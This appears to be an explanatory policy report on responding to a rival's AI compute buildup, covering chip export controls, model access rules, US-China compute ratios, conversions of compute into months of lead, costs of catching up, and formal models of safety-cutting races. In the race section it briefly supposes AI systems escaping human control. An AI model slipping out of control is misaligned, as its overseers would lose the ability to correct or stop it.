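# Responding to a Rival's AI Compute Buildup: Matching It or Controlling Deployment

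## What are the ways of responding to a rival's AI compute buildup?

An AI compute buildup is a large, fast increase in the computing power available to one country's AI developers. The United States and China are each carrying one out and watching the other's. A state can respond to a rival's buildup by matching it. It can also try to control how AI is deployed by deciding who gets advanced chips, who may use its models, and what its own firms may release at home. China and the United States already do both, so the practical question is usually how much of each to do.

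### What compute is

Compute means specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes three ways an AI company uses it. The first is *inference*, which means running models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work for customers. The second is capability research, which covers training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. The third is safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so an hour of chip time spent testing a model for dangerous behaviour can't be spent training its successor.

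*Training* is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and one training run takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Using the finished model to produce an answer, which is called *inference*, takes very few by comparison. But popular models give so many answers that inference can use more compute in total than training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects older company estimates that inference makes up 60% to 90% of machine-learning work. More compute can therefore mean better models, or the capacity to run existing ones for more people.

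A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, and sets no fixed threshold for training compute because the frontier moves as the technology advances.

### Why governments reach for compute

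Companies make AI from data, algorithms and compute, and they need skilled people to handle all three. Sastry and colleagues gave an early, full argument for why governments should act on compute rather than the other inputs. Part of their case is that compute matters a great deal. The amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Most of that growth must have come from developers buying far more chips, because the performance that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years.

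The rest of the case is about feasibility. Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that tracks the largest building sites through satellite images and public permits. Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it, and one user's chip time is not available to another. An algorithm is harder to control because anyone who has downloaded the paper can copy it at almost no cost. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

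Outsiders can also estimate how many AI chips exist. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's cumulative stock had the computing power of more than 15 million H100 chips, based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. Production depends on few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and in 2020 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the leading edge. That figure is old, but the industry remains concentrated. The five chip designers that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of AI compute.

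Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four of these properties and every other input much lower overall. They rated algorithms "low" on both detectability and excludability, and trained models "low" on detectability and "medium" on excludability.

The case for governing AI through compute has weaknesses, several of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledged. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, and most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the main policy instruments assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing rules based on compute thresholds cover only training and impose no duties based on inference, although a developer can gain extra capability at that stage by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a problem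 many times. In its illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, if combined with heavy inference. Controlling compute seems a good way to govern who can build large systems, but a poorer way to govern what people do with them.

### Four responses, sorted by what they act on

Much of the confusion in this area goes away if one asks what a given response acts on.

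| Response | What it acts on | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The state's own inputs | Subsidies or private investment in chips, data centres and power |
| Hardware controls | The rival's inputs | Export licences for chips, chipmaking machines and rented compute |
| Model access controls | The rival's use of the state's own models | Limits on who may use a model or hold a copy of it |
| Deployment rules | The state's own use of AI | Tests, registration or other conditions on release at home |

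Matching means increasing one's own compute or training investment in response to a rival's. Sastry and colleagues noted that the United States and the European Union had each provided $50 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. The opposite of matching is *pacing*, deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible.

Hardware controls are the most developed kind of denial. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026, it extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

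Model access controls are newer and can block more people than intended. In June 2026, an American directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American customers, until the government lifted the controls.

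China offers an example of deployment rules. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes Chinese registries of proprietary data and, in some cases, ethics committees that oversee how firms use algorithms.

"Controlling deployment" can refer to hardware controls, model access controls or release rules. A chip ban limits deployment because a rival without chips cannot run models at scale. An access rule limits what foreigners can do with a particular model, and a release rule limits what domestic firms can do with any model. A chip ban hurts the rival's developers and the chipmakers who lose sales, while a release rule hurts domestic developers but not the rival's. People who want to control deployment to keep a lead may want different laws from people who want to slow down risky releases.

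Sastry and colleagues expected any serious regime to include deployment rules but thought these inadequate by themselves against the most severe risks. One copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and a thief who steals the model's weights (its learned parameters) will ignore the rules. A model can also do damage inside the company that built it, before any release. They proposed regulating development as well, and using compute to keep track of it.

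In practice, states combine these responses. Chinese local governments issue vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting compute for training, while the central government regulates algorithms. American Affairs describes the United States as almost the opposite, with light federal rules on software and many legal obstacles to physical construction. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, combined several controls in one rule. It covered advanced chips and the weights of closed frontier models, and it required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the framework. It dropped the control on weights but tightened the controls on hardware, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls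 In The Cloud* (2026).

### Diffusion abroad and adoption at home

Policy papers use the word "diffusion" for two things. The AI Diffusion Framework dealt with the spread of chips and models to other countries. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman mean the same thing when they describe a contest with China to embed American systems abroad before rivals can spread their own. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the word for the widespread adoption of a new technology, including at home. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, quotes both usages and distinguishes them. He also cites a Microsoft report that is about "global AI diffusion" but measures use within each country. It ranks the United States 21st of 147, with 31.3% of working-age people using generative AI, against 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

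Here, *diffusion* means the spread of AI capabilities from the leader to other countries, and *adoption* means the use of AI by a country's own firms, government and armed forces. Diffusion may win customers abroad, but it may also help a rival catch up. Adoption carries less of that risk and may matter more in the long run. Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023 that a country's capacity to spread technology can predict its long-term growth better than its capacity to invent. China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to increase adoption, with a target of 70% "deep integration" of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

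### An early map of the export debate

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, December 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts American views on AI exports into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. It draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials.

Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips, large clusters and model weights within a small group of allies. They worry that a host government could steal models from a data centre on its soil, or seize the building if a breakthrough looked close. Some also argue that a race among four or five powers would leave each of them less room for safety testing than a race between two.

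Supporters of diffusion want American firms to sell widely and soon. Cloud customers find it expensive to switch, so whoever enters a market first may keep it. Customers who are refused can turn to China, and their spending can fund another country's industry. American controls on commercial satellites may have had that effect. Supporters also cite Britain's attempt to hoard textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which they say mostly shrank the market for British firms.

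A government using a strategy of leverage attaches conditions to access. A buyer might have to secure its data centres, report AI incidents or remove Chinese equipment, and some proponents would also ask for concessions unrelated to AI. A government that misjudges its bargaining power either gives away a major technology for too little in return or loses the deal to China. Negotiation also takes time. Microsoft repeatedly complained about how long it waited for licences to supply its Emirati partner G42.

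The cases for control and diffusion depend on different expectations about timing. Holding a rival back even briefly may be very valuable if sudden breakthroughs are near. But if AI spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did, a brief delay achieves little and the lost markets are a real cost. Neither camp could prove its forecast in 2024, and governments have to choose a policy before they know which forecast is right.

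A strategy of control combines two of the four responses, hardware controls and model access controls. A strategy of leverage keeps both kinds of control and uses them to bargain. A strategy of diffusion gives up most of these controls, though some of its supporters accept limited ones on chips. Winter-Levy calls these groupings crude and points out that a person can support controls on chips while opposing controls on software. Matching hardly figures in the dispute. Nearly all the analysts and companies already agreed in substance on permitting reform for energy, more skilled immigration and more federal research money, and they argued about what to add to those policies.

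### Leader, follower, or too small to match

Winter-Levy maps the options of the leader, the state with the most capable models and the best chips to withhold. A follower has less to withhold, so its main choices are to match the leader's buildup, to adopt AI faster, and to find ways around the leader's controls. It may still have leverage elsewhere in the supply chain. China, for example, responded to the American chip rules with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

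Most states are too small to match a rival's compute buildup. Chatham House, the British think tank, defines middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. Brookings agrees that no middle power can match those two countries across the whole AI supply chain, from chips to applications. Even the systems that middle powers build themselves often depend on the leader. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robotics and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which are subject to American jurisdiction.

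A state too small to match a rival's buildup can still have hardware controls of its own, as the Netherlands does through ASML. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that the Dutch and Japanese governments were unwilling to stop their firms from servicing chipmaking machines already installed in Chinese plants, and it judged the American strategy flawed as long as that servicing continued.

Any state can judge a response by its effects on safety and on competitive position. Safety is how unlikely it is that AI systems, no matter whose, will cause serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Competitive position is how the state compares with its rival in the capability of its models and in its economic and military use of them. A common measure of competitive position is the *lead*, the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level.

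A deployment rule can increase safety research while shrinking a state's lead in AI capability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leading state's developers have 100 units of compute and put 50 into inference, 45 into capability research and 5 into safety research, while the rival's developers put 40 into capability research. The leading state then adopts a deployment rule that requires much more testing before release, and its developers comply by moving 10 units from capability research to safety research. Safety research triples to 15 units, but capability research falls to 35, below the rival's 40. If progress depends mainly on the compute used for capability research, the lead begins to shrink.

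Even the gain in safety is less certain than it looks, because if the rival tests less and eventually draws ahead, the most capable model in the world will have had less testing. In theory, matching could avoid this. With ten more units of compute, the leader's developers could keep 15 units on safety and restore capability research to 45. This would require paying for the extra chips, and it would work only if the rival did not add more compute in response.

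## What does a compute buildup buy, and what would it take to match one?

The United States has between 7 and 16 times as much AI compute as China. Most of that range comes from differences in what is counted, not from disagreement about facts.

The lower figure counts chips by location. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. Applying the shares to that total gives roughly 12.3 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.7 million in China.

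The Chinese number is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of 2 million. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end China would have nearly 3 million in total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, using Epoch AI's data on chip ownership and measuring chips by power draw. This measure somewhat overstates China's position because its chips do less work per watt.

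A country's share of AI compute can differ a good deal depending on whether it is counted by ownership or by location. Epoch AI calculates from records of chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The American share by location is nearly the same, but this is a coincidence, since these firms also run data centres abroad.

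The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives higher ratios. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US can get access to about 10 times as much compute as China and can produce 50 to 100 times as much. The gap in access is smaller because Chinese firms also buy, rent and smuggle chips that others make. Another IFP estimate, reported in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, is that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones.

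The gap in spending is similar to the gap in chip counts by location. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American firms would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The ratio is 7.5 to 1, though the figures come second-hand from a trading news site. Single sites differ by more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

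Power figures are harder to compare. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts when their total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). ChinaTalk, in an analysis of the November rule on rented chips, cites an expected 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States by the end of 2026. The US figure is larger than the global one mainly because data centres also house ordinary computing and need cooling.

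### What developers do with more compute

How the leading developers divide their compute among training, experiments and inference has changed a great deal in under three years.

Training now has two main stages. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. *Post-training* covers all later training, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, cites these figures in an essay on American fears about China.

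The remainder, mostly inference, would have risen from 28% to 38%. Both shares are well below the older estimates Sastry and colleagues collected. But those estimates described machine-learning work at large technology companies, while the SemiAnalysis figures cover two firms that mainly build frontier models. Fist and colleagues also report that leading AI companies use more compute to develop new models than to serve existing ones.

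Pre-training runs can grow even as pre-training's share of compute falls. Suppose the two companies' compute grew only as fast as the world's, 3.3-fold a year, for two and a half years. They would then have about 20 times as much as at the start, and 7% of that is about twice as much as 67% of the original amount. Their compute probably grew faster than the world's, as Epoch AI has found.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released internal measurements of perplexity that give some evidence of what each stage contributed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so it mostly reflects pre-training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and from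 models that reason at length before answering. Pre-training has improved again since GPT-5.3. But OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

The value of experiments is harder to quantify, but they may matter more than any single training run. A lab finds better methods by trying many ideas at a modest scale, and a lab with few chips can try only some of them. According to Qian, Chinese labs struggle to recruit researchers who work in the United States partly because a shortage of compute leaves researchers less free to experiment.

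Inference used to be mainly something that developers sold, but it is now also an input to research, because AI agents write code and run experiments for the people building the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That was up 62% in a month, and usage at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, probably more than many of these researchers' salaries, though OpenAI's own cost is lower. The agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These are a company's measurements of its own product, but they suggest that a country with more chips can now also get more research labour from them.

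Revenue from customers pays for the next round of chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that such advantages reinforce each other, because the country with the most compute can train the best systems, deploy them widely, and run the experiments that make the next ones cheaper.

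### Converting a compute ratio into months

A formula converts a ratio of compute into months of lead, given an assumed growth rate for the leader's effective compute. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles.

Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's own effective compute grows *g*-fold each year. Then *t* months ago the leader had less than it has now by a factor of *g* to the power *t*/12. The lead is the value of *t* at which that factor equals *R*, because at that time the leader had what the follower has today. Taking logarithms gives

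months = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimated from how capability has historically scaled with compute that the 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

Sastry and colleagues found that the physical compute used in notable training runs has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. Egan cites research showing that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 11.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold increase takes 12 × ln(16) / ln(11.3), or 13.7 months, which is the length of the lead. Better algorithms contribute a factor of about 3.3 to that increase,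 and additional hardware contributes about 4.9.

Effective compute would have to grow 13-fold a year to give exactly 13 months. The agreement between these estimates is encouraging, but they all draw on much the same history of published models, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate, as the following table shows.

| Compute ratio | Growth 4× a year | 9× a year | 13× a year | 30× a year |
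|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 12 months | 8 months | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| 7 to 1 | 17 months | 11 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10 to 1 | 20 months | 13 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 16 to 1 | 24 months | 15 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 50 to 1 | 34 months | 21 months | 18 months | 14 months |

The first column of results leaves out algorithmic progress altogether. Anyone who does this will conclude that a 16-fold advantage is worth two years.

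When progress is faster, the same compute ratio gives a lead of fewer months. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, which measures AI capabilities, investigated Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If effective compute drives capability, doubling the pace doubles ln(*g*). The 13-month lead would then shrink to 6.5 months, or to between about 4 and 10 months over METR's range. The follower's models would be as far behind in capability as before, but the leader would have reached their level more recently.

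METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that do AI research. If the leader can keep the resulting methods secret, its advantage in effective compute will grow beyond 16 to 1 and offset some of the lost months. The acceleration also may not be general. Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration, while thezvi argues that the change is clear only if one counts unreleased models.

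The Institute's August figures also fit the formula less well than the earlier ones. Fist and colleagues give a 10-fold advantage in access to compute, a lead of about 8 months, and about 7 more months that the United States could gain by countering distillation. Without distillation, the lead would be about 15 months. But at 13-fold annual growth, a 10-fold advantage gives a lead of only 11 months, and a 15-month lead would mean growth of just 6.3-fold a year. The 7 months come from an unnamed American industry estimate, which may explain the mismatch. It seems safer to treat the compute advantage as a lead of roughly 11 to 15 months than to rely on the 13-fold growth rate.

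The formula also gives the lead as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, which may differ from the time the follower needs to catch up. If the leader stopped today, a follower whose effective compute grew more slowly than the leader's had would need longer than the lead to catch up.

### Why the lead in capability is shorter

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which compares them on an index combining many benchmarks. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that recent restrictions could stretch it to nine.

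These estimates probably all understate the lead a little. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk notes that American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

Even so, a lag of seven to nine months is shorter than the compute ratio implies. The formula already includes general improvement in algorithms, so the follower must be making up the difference with something else it gets from the leader.

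Under the formula, cutting a lead from 13 months to 6.5 is equivalent to cutting the compute ratio from 16 to its square root, 4. Learning from the leader would then help Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their compute, which may be why American policymakers now worry about it nearly as much as about chips. But there is little evidence for the size of the effect. The Institute calibrated its estimate partly on the distillation experiments that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan as saying that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan co-wrote the Institute's August report, so his estimate is hardly independent.

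Distillation is only one way to save by going second. ChinaTalk calls the broader practice "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. Frontier labs pay high prices for new datasets and for the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, which sellers often offer more widely and at far lower prices a few months later. In ChinaTalk's illustration, a lab that waits gets the same training result for a tenth of the price and can spend the savings elsewhere.

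Methods also spread, because researchers publish, talk to each other and change employers, and because knowing that something is possible makes it easier to attempt. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Several labs also produced reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one, o1.

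A more flattering explanation is that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more efficient. DeepSeek has found ways to do more with fewer chips. But ChinaTalk doubts that this accounts for much, citing an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better software sooner. Labs with more compute can run more experiments, and Chinese innovations also help American labs. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and has lobbied for tighter export controls, says they have talent but are close to the frontier largely because of distillation and loopholes in existing controls.

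National totals can also make a follower look weaker than it is in a race to build a single model. Most AI compute does not belong to the frontier labs, and the American share is split among several rival companies with many customers. A government that gathered its chips into one project could do more than its national share suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that the frontier-grade compute Chinese firms rent abroad equals about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argued in April 2025 that export controls affect a whole ecosystem of developers and users more easily than they affect a single training run.

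A country that matches or steals a rival's model still needs chips to run it at scale, so it could be seven months behind on benchmarks and much further behind in how much work its AI systems do.

### Chips, memory, power and money

China's first bottleneck in matching a rival's compute buildup is chip manufacturing, according to Epoch AI, which says Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading domestic alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, though Huawei plans large improvements in its chips by 2030.

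Huawei designs its Ascend chips but depends on other companies to make them, mainly SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it draws fine patterns with older deep-ultraviolet equipment and repeats some steps several times. Each repetition adds cost and another chance of a defect, which lowers the *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Fist and colleagues note that even this limited production relies on machines from the United States and its allies.

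High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit. It is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and without it a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. China's main hope for a domestic supply is the memory maker CXMT. Epoch AI projects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, even if Huawei made more chips each year, because Nvidia is growing so fast. This implies that CXMT will not fill the gap soon.

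Replacing Nvidia's chips also means rewriting software. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its libraries from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to CANN, Huawei's open-source equivalent. This work takes engineers' time away from improving models.

Power is the scarcer input in the United States. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. The same article cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that American data centres will need 426 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 9% of the country's electricity. Egan says permitting rules threaten American plans for data centres and chip plants, and warns that countries with ready energy and fewer rules could build frontier-scale sites faster.

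China's abundant electricity is only a limited advantage. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China trails the United States in electricity per person. Cheap power lets Chinese firms run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a lack of chips. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took a similar view in defending its scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It acknowledged China's talent and its advantage in infrastructure but still thought compute would decide the outcome.

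Sources disagree about whether money limits Chinese labs. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that limited capital and export controls both hold back the labs, startups in particular. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company had the money and could not get the chips. Both can be right, because a well-funded lab is limited by the supply of chips, while a startup may run out of money first. Egan reports that the state is putting close to $100 billion into chip production through its national investment fund. Private investment in AI, however, was only $12.4 billion in China in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States.

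The longer a state takes to match the leader's compute, the more of every other input it needs. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and a chip plant takes several. If the leader's stock of compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a state that needs two years to respond must aim for about 11 times what the leader has now to match it.

### What drawing level would cost

Dividing the world's annual AI capital spending by the compute added each year gives a rough price for compute. Epoch AI puts that spending at close to $1 trillion. A stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents that grows 3.3-fold in a year adds about 39 million, so each one costs about $25,000, including its share of the building and the power supply. The figure could easily be half or twice that, since some of this year's spending pays for sites that will open later. As a check on this price, the 28 million that the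 United States would need to add to keep its share would cost about $710 billion, not far from Goldman Sachs's figure of $764 billion.

Suppose first that the United States adds no more compute. To close the whole gap, China would need another 10.6 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $265 billion. That is two and a half times what its four big technology firms plan to spend in 2026. The sum is large, but a determined government could raise it.

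But the United States is still adding compute, and after another year of growth at the recent rate it would have about 41 million H100-equivalents. To match that, China would have to add 39 million in the same year, which would cost about $970 billion, more than nine times its big firms' planned spending.

China could not buy the chips either. If Nvidia supplies about 60% of the world's new compute, in line with its share of the existing stock, it makes about 24 million H100-equivalents a year and Huawei makes less than 1 million. At that rate, Huawei would need 11 years to supply even the smaller amount, which would close the gap only if the United States stopped adding compute.

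Power would be the easy part for China. The stock of 15 million H100-equivalents needed just over 10 gigawatts, or about two-thirds of a kilowatt each. At that rate, the 39 million would draw 26 gigawatts, about 5% of the generating capacity that China added in 2025. If Chinese chips needed three times as much power for the same work, the figure would still be under 15%. The 28 million that the United States needs to keep its share would draw 19 gigawatts, or 35% of the capacity it added that year. These percentages understate the strain in both countries because much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which run well below their rated output.

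Catching up fully is demanding, so a follower might settle for gaining a few months. At 13-fold annual growth, gaining one month takes about 24% more compute than a country would otherwise have. China has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so it would need to buy about 400,000 more, for $10 billion. The United States would need to buy 2.9 million more, for $73 billion, to extend its lead by one month. A month costs the leader about seven times what it costs the follower because the leader starts with seven times as much compute. To keep the month it gained, the buyer also has to keep the larger stock growing at the old rate.

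These prices assume that developers get a constant share of their country's chips and that the other side does not respond. If both sides buy 24% more, both spend the money but the lead in months stays the same.

A smaller state would struggle to match even one company's compute. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $30 billion, and by the time a new entrant had built that much, Anthropic would have several times more. Europe 2031 projects that all of Europe will hold only about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031. The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most by working with the leader, the United States. Under a deal announced in May 2025, it planned a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, all of which need American approval.

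## Does matching a rival make AI development less safe?

When two rivals each add the same proportion of compute, neither gains on the other, and both may end up less secure than before. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*, and Robert Jervis gave the classic account of it in 1978. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less secure, so they arm in reply, and the first state then faces stronger rivals than before, even if nobody wants a war. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when a state cannot tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI compute seems to meet at least the second condition, because the same data centre can run software for a hospital or an army.

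Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the dilemma to a race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A state that joins the race could lose it, end up in an unintended war, or build systems that nobody can control. War becomes more likely partly because inspectors cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so two governments could both enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If so, an American push to get there first might provoke a race that the United States could lose.

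In arms-race theory, matching a rival can be justified. The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes races that a state's circumstances justify from races that leave it worse off than restraint would have. Matching can be right if the rival would expand regardless, since the state would then get nothing in return for restraint. It can also be right if falling behind would expose the state to coercion. In James Fearon's account of bargaining between states, what a government can demand depends on how well it would do in a fight, so a rival that pulls ahead can demand more.

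Much of the American buildup would probably happen even if China held back, because most of the money comes from companies that expect to sell the computing power or use it to make products. The risk of coercion is harder to judge. Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts this because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues answer that groundless fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to strike.

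These arguments are about how safe states are from each other, but competition might also make the AI systems themselves more dangerous if developers who fear losing cut back on testing. Researchers have built several formal models of that possibility, with different results about when it happens.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early and very simple model. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's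 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth just under *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses safety of Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is larger than the enmity.

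In this model, matching makes disaster more likely when the follower does it but less likely when the leader does. With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the follower builds more compute and narrows the gap to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. The follower still loses the race, and its buildup has only forced the leader to take more risk. If the leader then builds enough to restore the gap to 0.6, the risk falls back to 40%.

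Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They average the risk over capabilities drawn at random for each team, between 0 and some maximum. The table uses their formulas with a maximum of 1.5, so differences in capability can matter somewhat more than differences in safety.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
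|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 63% | 63% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut safety. Adding a third team also raises the risk here, which bears on states that are too small to match the leaders but might fund a frontier developer of their own. (When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, an extra team can lower the risk instead, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.)

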